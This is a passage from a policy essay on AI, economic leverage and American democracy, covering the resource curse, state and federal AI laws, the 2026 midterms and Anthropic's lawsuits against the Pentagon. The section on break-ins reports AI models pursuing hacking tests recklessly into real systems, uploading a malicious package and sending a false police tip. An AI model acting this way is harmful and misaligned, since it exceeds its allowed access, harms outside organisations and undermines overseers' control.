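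Ross found some support for each of three explanations of why oil wealth hinders democracy. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also afford larger security forces. And oil wealth may not bring the social changes that usually come with growth and tend to lead to democracy. The first two explanations apply directly to a government that gets its money from AI.

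Oil countries may have been different even before they found oil, so *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) compares countries with their own past, using records that go back as far as 1800. Of the 53 countries it studied that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. The paper's statistical tests found no resource curse either.

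*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if only larger producers are counted as oil countries.

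They also point out that Haber and Menaldo needed a comparison group, because many oil countries did become more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil improved much more over the same years. This seems right, and it makes the later evidence for a curse more convincing than the null result over two centuries. But the estimated effect is modest. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by between 1 and 5 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assumed the curse began.

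The most important finding for the United States, which Andersen and Ross report in a footnote, is that other studies show oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical. They think the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they note that Mexico and Indonesia became democratic despite their oil, while the United States and Canada stayed democratic throughout their resource booms.

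The research on oil gives some reason to expect that AI would strengthen the Chinese Communist Party, and little reason to expect that new revenue alone would end American democracy. It can't rule out that AI would end it, because oil reduces a government's need for taxpayers but not its need for workers and soldiers. The Shah of Iran had managed for years without much tax from his subjects, but he still needed workers to pump the oil. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut Iran's exports to almost nothing, and he fled in January 1979. He would have been in a much stronger position if machines had done the pumping and the policing.

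The change in the 1970s also shows that it matters who receives the money. If a few AI companies kept most of the profits, they would resemble the old oil companies, and the government might be the weaker party. If the government taxed them heavily or took them over, it would look more like an oil state.

### Armies and taxes on the rich

Governments have also needed people to fight. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2012) studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries over almost two centuries. They found very strong evidence that fighting wars with mass armies led to higher taxes on large inheritances, but little evidence that extending the vote did. American income tax followed the same pattern, with the top rate rising from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

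This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's expectation that the vote would bring redistribution by itself. It also suggests that voters get less from the rich when the government doesn't need those voters as soldiers. But Scheve and Stasavage's explanation in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) is mainly about fairness and doesn't require soldiers to threaten anyone. When a government conscripts poor men to fight, people think it should also tax rich men more heavily.

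Technology created the mass army and then made it less useful. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) examined 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railways let governments move and feed enormous armies in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons reduced the need for them in the late twentieth. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945 and has about a tenth as many on active duty today, out of a much larger population.

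No Americans lost the vote when their government stopped needing so many soldiers. In 1971 the country had lowered the voting age to 18, largely because it seemed wrong to send people to Vietnam who couldn't vote. The draft ended in 1973, and 18-year-olds can still vote. The top rate of income tax did fall, from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, but the end of the draft was only one of many possible causes. This is only a partial test, because 18-year-olds still work.

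Military service didn't guarantee political rights. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, and most of those from the South still couldn't vote when they came home.

### When employers needed workers and repressed them

The Southern case is a serious problem for the idea that people have power because others need their work. Southern landowners depended on Black workers to pick their cotton. But according to the Academy's summary of Acemoglu and Robinson's work, landowners responded to the end of slavery by making it hard for these workers to leave, taking away their votes and using violence. They repressed the workers partly because they needed their labour and wanted to keep their wages low.

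Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and more than nine-tenths by the end of the 1960s. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, so Black Southerners regained the vote as landowners stopped needing their labour. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie have argued that mechanisation weakened Southern politicians' opposition to federal welfare programmes, because landowners no longer had to keep their workers dependent on them.

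Automation can therefore remove a motive for oppression. But Black Americans also had other sources of leverage by then. Millions had moved to Northern cities, where they had jobs and votes, and their boycotts hurt Southern businesses. People who could offer only farm work did badly. In the Mississippi Delta, many families whom landowners no longer needed went hungry in the late 1960s.

This suggests that a government that doesn't need people's work may be less inclined to exploit them but more willing to neglect them. Whether that neglect becomes dangerous depends on whether people can still make the government pay attention. Voting helped Black Southerners do this because the federal government was prepared to enforce their right to vote.

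### Norway and pensioners

Norway is the best-known objection to the resource curse. All men could vote there from 1898 and all women from 1913, decades before the country found large amounts of oil in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78% and has saved enough to build one of the world's largest investment funds. It still has free elections, independent courts and good public services.

Norwegians haven't lost their economic leverage, though. Most of them work, very few in the oil industry, and they pay income tax and a 25% sales tax. In Ross's ranking, which mostly uses figures from 1995, fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's economy, compared with 46% of Kuwait's. The government put most of the oil money in the fund, when it could have used it to abolish most taxes, and its guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year. Norway's institutions survived the oil and helped people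 keep their leverage by ensuring that the government still needed their taxes.

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, comes closer to the situation that AI might create. After independence in 1968 it grew rich from phosphate, which mostly foreign workers mined, and it had no income tax until 2014. It still held competitive elections. In 2014 its government barred the chief justice from the country and suspended several opposition members of parliament, but in 2019 the president lost his seat. Democracy can evidently last for decades where the government hardly needs its citizens' taxes. But Nauru's rulers had no robot army, and in such a small country nearly everyone knows a politician.

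Pensioners are a better test inside the United States, because most do no paid work, yet politicians fear them. About 75% of citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with about 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Social Security and Medicare, which pay for their pensions and health care, take about a third of federal spending. In 2005 President Bush tried to move part of Social Security into private accounts. His party controlled both chambers of Congress, but neither held a vote on the plan.

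One possible explanation is that voting alone is enough to make politicians respond to people. Another is that working people protect pensioners because they have elderly parents, expect to grow old themselves and believe that pensioners earned their benefits through decades of payroll tax.

Comparing pensioners with other people who don't work helps separate these explanations. In 1996 Congress ended the guarantee of cash aid for poor families with children and required many parents to work. About 68 of every 100 poor families with children received this aid that year, but only 21 did by 2020. In 2025 Congress required many adults to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, but left Social Security pensions alone. Poor adults can vote too, so the right to vote isn't enough to secure the protection pensioners have.

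But poor people vote much less often than pensioners, which might explain the difference even without support from workers. The political scientist Andrea Campbell has shown that Social Security made older Americans more active in politics by giving them money, free time and something to defend. A generous basic income might do the same for people who lost their jobs to AI. Unlike poor families, they would also be a majority.

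These examples show that institutions can protect people who have lost some of their leverage, sometimes for decades. But in both Norway and the United States, most other adults still worked. If AI took those workers' jobs, neither they nor the pensioners would have a working population to protect them.

### American pay and taxes so far

American workers still had a great deal of economic leverage in the latest official figures available. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in January 2026 that labour received 53.8% of the income produced by non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. At that share, a strike by a tenth of workers would still reduce output by about 5%.

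AI can't have caused most of the decline. The share was above 60% in 2000 and had already fallen to around 57% by the early 2010s, a decade before ChatGPT came out. Economists usually blame a mix of foreign competition, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, since output per hour was rising quickly at the time, but one quarter's figures aren't enough to tell.

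The evidence that AI has affected particular groups is better. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to study young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. In August 2025 they reported that employment among those aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. People that young earn a small part of the country's wages, so even a large effect on them would barely change labour's overall share.

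The government also still got most of its income from people. In the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income taxes brought in about 51% of federal revenue and payroll taxes another 33%, for a combined 84%, the same as a year earlier. The share from corporate taxes fell from 11% to 9%, partly because a new law let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. The warning sign described in The Intelligence Curse, a large rise in the share of revenue from companies, had therefore not appeared. The boom in AI investment may have delayed it, because companies that buy more computers get larger immediate deductions.

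The 84% overstates how much the government depends on ordinary workers. Individual income tax also falls on dividends and on profits from selling shares, and the top 1% of taxpayers paid about 40% of it in 2022. If AI moved income from wages to shareholders, payroll taxes would fall, but income tax might rise enough to hide much of the change. The government could come to rely on a small number of very rich people while the share of its revenue from individuals stayed about the same.

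## What states, Congress, voters and the press have done about AI

In 2025 and 2026 the American government still depended on its people's work and taxes, so AI hadn't yet weakened the checks that rest on economic leverage. Those years are therefore a fairly easy test of how American institutions handle AI. If the institutions did badly, ordinary politics must be to blame, and they would probably do worse once AI had replaced most workers.

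### State laws and the attempts to stop them

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote left states free to regulate AI, but Congress passed no AI safety rules of its own.

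That September, California enacted the first state law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), and New York followed in December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a similar federal law.

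| | California | New York | House draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to developers with | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Explain in the framework how the company responds |
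| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million a day |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Congress hasn't passed it |

Neither state law lets officials block the release of a model they think is dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024.

There is little evidence that these laws have changed what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California required them. But a company can no longer quietly drop its framework, and California can now fine it for breaking its own rules, which used to be only promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI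 replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order to curb state AI laws, which the Senate had refused to do by legislation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI rules the administration found "onerous" could also lose some federal broadband money.

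A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Normally only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can override one. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the order. New York's governor signed that state's frontier law about a week after the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that the White House had shown no sign of withholding money. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies.

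Colorado is the one state where federal pressure may have worked. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that AI didn't discriminate against people in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people when they use AI. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

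The lawsuits weren't the only reason for the change. Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it to June 2026, so the original never took effect. People who thought it was a bad law could call its replacement a successful correction. But if the lawsuits were decisive, the administration got much of what it wanted without having to prove its case to a judge.

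It then turned to the FTC. On 1 July, two days after the Supreme Court confirmed that Trump could fire FTC commissioners, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a new policy statement. The statement says that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC told the commission that it had no such power. If the commission had included Democrats, it would probably have published a dissent as well.

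### Whether Congress should override the states

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said this covered the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

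Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. A state can currently demand more of developers than other states do. Under the draft, a state that wanted stricter rules would have had to wait for Congress, which had repeatedly failed to act.

The draft would have limited experimentation less than the ten-year ban, because states could still have set different rules for uses such as deciding disability claims. But it would have stopped states from acting on frontier models when Congress doesn't.

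The industry's case for one national rulebook is mainly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its guess about how much state laws slow adoption. The concern about conflicting rules is more reasonable than the estimate, because a small company may struggle to follow dozens of different laws. However, the main duties in the frontier laws apply to companies that can easily afford lawyers.

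In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. She hadn't published the full text by the end of the month.

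As of early December 2026, the states had largely kept their power to regulate AI. The executive order remained, but Congress hadn't overridden any state AI laws. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws to certify independent AI evaluators, register AI auditors and stop employers from relying on AI alone for firing decisions. But states had used very little of their power to restrain the companies building the most powerful models.

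### How the public learned of the break-ins

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

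According to the *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, and OpenAI's models broke into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites. The known damage was small, so these incidents are the kind of warning shots that Erich Grunewald hoped an open society would notice.

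People learned of the incidents mainly because the companies disclosed them. British government testers reported one, and journalists pressed for details of others. No American agency had the job of looking for them, and the affected organisations did little to reveal them. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, and the police called a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had the tip all along but had no way to know that an AI had sent it.

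If outsiders can't recognise an incident when it happens to them, they depend more on companies acting on warnings from their own staff. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI employees had warned that the company was supervising its model tests too loosely, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Peter Buxtun's superiors had ignored his complaints about the Tuskegee study in much the same way. The newspaper's sources spoke up far sooner than Buxtun did, but the public still learned of their warnings only after OpenAI's models had got into outside systems.

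California's reporting law probably didn't cover most of these cases. It requires companies to report a loss of control that injures or kills somebody, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a model breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the law doesn't seem to require a report. A company might therefore have been able to keep such an incident quiet legally, and there could be other incidents that nobody has disclosed.

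Anthropic responded sensibly to its own findings by quickly and voluntarily suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### The researcher, the slowdown and the accord

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". His post spread widely, and the next day Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in.

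In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei asked the industry to increase models' capabilities more slowly. He also promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems from within the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day to match this commitment. Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar promise.

The resignation of one employee, Coxon, led to promises from the heads of two leading laboratories in only four days. Coxon does not deserve all the credit, since the break-ins had already been in the news for six weeks and Amodei had presumably been thinking about a slowdown before Coxon resigned. But the resignation is the sort of public dissent that Jackson Wagner looked for in China and did not find.

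It had much less effect in Washington. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Madison designed the American system so that it wouldn't depend on having such a president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. His comment matters to the case for an American lead because it shows that the closeness of the race had become a reason not to correct mistakes.

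Some Republicans disagreed. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had a bill to make the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft would also have overridden state laws.

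None of these bills reached a vote before the election. By 29 September the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senators also tried to pass two safety bills by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. One, from the Republican John Kennedy, would have required an emergency "kill switch" for advanced AI, and the other came from the Democrat Mark Warner. Republicans blocked both, and Ted Cruz objected to Warner's, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

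These objections don't show that most senators opposed the bills, because nobody counted votes. Senators often object to the shortcut when they want to amend a bill. But bills normally go through committees, and Cruz chaired the one where the main talks had stalled.

Companies kept acting on their own. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it announced it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

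On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

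The accord created no regulator and no penalties. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started the discussions and circulated wording that ended up in the accord. Auditors could still make a difference if companies gave them full access and let them publish what they found. But a company could choose a friendly auditor or leave the accord, and nobody could take it to court for doing so.

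The FTC may be able to enforce such promises. It can punish companies that deceive consumers, and it has used this power against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. It could perhaps treat a false claim about safety audits the same way. However, the president who signed the accord can now fire any commissioner who tries to bring such a case.

People could also use the courts to attack the slowdown. On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating it. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. The lawsuit may well fail, but it shows a drawback of dividing power so widely that almost anyone can contest a decision, since people can contest corrections as well as mistakes.

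### Data centres and the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

Most of the AI industry's political spending went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, whose large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

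Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's frontier AI law and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation.

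After that the industry became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was the $4.8 million that groups linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

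That doesn't prove voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Republicans did badly almost everywhere, and a Republican with the same views and no help from the industry might have lost too. But $79 million wasn't enough to overcome an unfavourable year, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that AI companies can already buy elections, though the companies could spend much more next time.

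Voters were clearest in their opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that this opposition also helped shape several important races.

AI's effect on votes in the congressional elections is much harder to estimate. An AP-NORC poll published about a month before the election found that only 17% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living, and the war with Iran was unpopular too. The issues also overlap. Many opponents of data centres blame them for higher electricity bills, so a vote against Graham over those bills was about both AI and prices. AI probably helped Democrats in some places, but they would very likely have won the House without it.

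People who live near a proposed data centre worry about water, noise and power bills, and would do so even if AI were perfectly safe, so their opposition isn't the same as support for AI safety. Blocking a data centre can slow AI development a little, or move it to another county or country, but it doesn't make a company test its models or report a break-in. Still, voters can use this form of control directly, without waiting for Congress or persuading the president, and AI companies need land and electricity.

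### New officeholders, same policy

The election replaced many of the people who make AI policy, but the executive order against state laws, the voluntary accord and the federal agencies' friendly approach to the industry all remained in place the day after. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will be able to demand documents, call executives and officials to testify, and refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. They will also choose the committee chairs, so disagreement in Cruz's committee should no longer stall a safety bill.

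To pass a binding law, Democrats will need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. They will be far short of both thresholds without Republican help. Their best chance may be to attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump doesn't want to veto, or to offer him something he wants. The industry wants a national rulebook, which gives them something to bargain with, though Trahan's new outline offers much less of one than her first draft did.

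Democrats also disagree among themselves. In June, Trahan was willing to override state laws, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes doing so if the federal standard is weak. A party that won partly because people dislike data centres may find it easier to restrict them than to agree on how to test a frontier model.

### What anyone could force a company to do

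An optimist can point to the speed of these events. Within two months of Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July, several companies had admitted to break-ins, two leading laboratories had promised to slow down, and one of them had paused training and shelved a model. Voters voted about five weeks later. By contrast, in the telephone records case, the government took almost two and a half years after the lawsuit to stop. No comparable series of admissions came out of China in those months, although its laboratories may have had similar accidents.

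A pessimist can reply that the companies chose to do nearly all of it. They decided what to disclose, how much to slow down and for how long. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the company may have fixed whatever was wrong with GPT-6.1, or it may have lowered its standards because competitors were catching up. Outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account to judge which had happened.

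The two readings mostly agree on the facts but differ on what would have happened if a company had refused. Suppose a laboratory had discovered in August 2026 that its model was breaking into government systems, but had kept quiet and carried on training. An employee might have gone to the press, as several did at OpenAI, and customers might have left. California could have fined the laboratory if it had broken its own safety framework. The Justice Department could perhaps have used existing computer crime law, but this usually requires proof that a person intended the break-in. No state regulator could have ordered the laboratory to stop training, and Congress would have had to pass a law to do so.

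Trump was right that the president already has considerable power over these companies, through criminal law, government contracts and export controls. He had more power to restrain frontier AI than anyone else, but he saw no need to because he thought the danger was a hoax. The people most worried about the technology had little power to restrain it.

The optimist has the better case on the public's ability to learn of mistakes, because reporters, employees and some of the companies themselves disclosed the problem while it was still small. But the pessimist has the better case on the ability to make an unwilling company stop, and that failure had more to do with one party's control of Washington than with AI. Divided government could change that in 2027. If Congress can't get a law past Trump, the next opportunity will probably come when a new president takes office on 20 January 2029,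 almost two and a half years after Anthropic's first disclosure. That is about the same delay as in the telephone records case, but AI is becoming more capable every month, which the NSA's programme was not.

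## What the courts did when the Pentagon penalised an AI company

President Trump made little use of his power over AI companies to make them more careful, but he did use it against Anthropic, which wanted to limit what the armed forces could do with its models. Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, and by December it had won one case and lost another. The cases test whether judges will correct the executive branch when it says national security is at stake, and whether a supplier can restrain a government by refusing its terms.

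### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a person making the decision. The Pentagon worked under these terms for two years and gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

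In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

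Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree, or the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. Hegseth also raised using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

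Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal findings that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

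Very few officials will risk their careers over which chatbot their office uses. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several other agencies complied and began removing Claude within days.

### The California case

Hegseth had relied on two laws. Congress requires disputes under one of them to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that generally can't be the first court to hear other kinds of claim. Anthropic therefore had to file two cases, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains. It filed both on 9 March.

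The California case went to Rita Lin, a Biden-appointed district judge in San Francisco. On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, she issued an injunction that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations. The injunction didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to a competitor. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay. On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on most of its claims.

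Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government's own words made the last point easy to prove. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the government's entire written case, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

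The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin thought it had failed. She pointed out that government lawyers also worried that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude even after signing, and concluded that signing wouldn't have spared the company. Her argument is weak because Hegseth had plainly offered to leave Anthropic alone if it signed.

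Her other evidence is stronger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The breadth of the penalties also suggests the aim was to punish the company. A disagreement over military contracts can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the agency that oversees housing finance had to stop, or why an aircraft manufacturer couldn't use Claude to design a civilian airliner.

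Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted, because the government had shown no emergency that justified acting so quickly.

Finally, she held that the designation broke the law it relied on, section 3252, which dates from 2010 and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the company can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The law also didn't allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

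Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost some claims against agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps.

### The Washington case

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose wording is broader. The risk it covers includes the possibility that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its function.

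On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend this designation while they reviewed it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during the war with Iran. They agreed to hear the case quickly, but they considered only Anthropic's potential financial losses and not what other suppliers would learn from its treatment.

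At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, also a Republican appointee, dissented, so the split wasn't simply a matter of party.

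In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas reasoned that Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that these refusals had stopped government users more than once, and that a dispute about an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

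Anthropic's lack of access to installed models didn't persuade the majority either. It said the Pentagon will want new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Hegseth could therefore make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. The majority thought any failure to give notice had done no harm, because Anthropic received the evidence on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth turned the company down on 3 June. It also rejected the retaliation claim, because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

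Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the words before it in the Act, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that it covers only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

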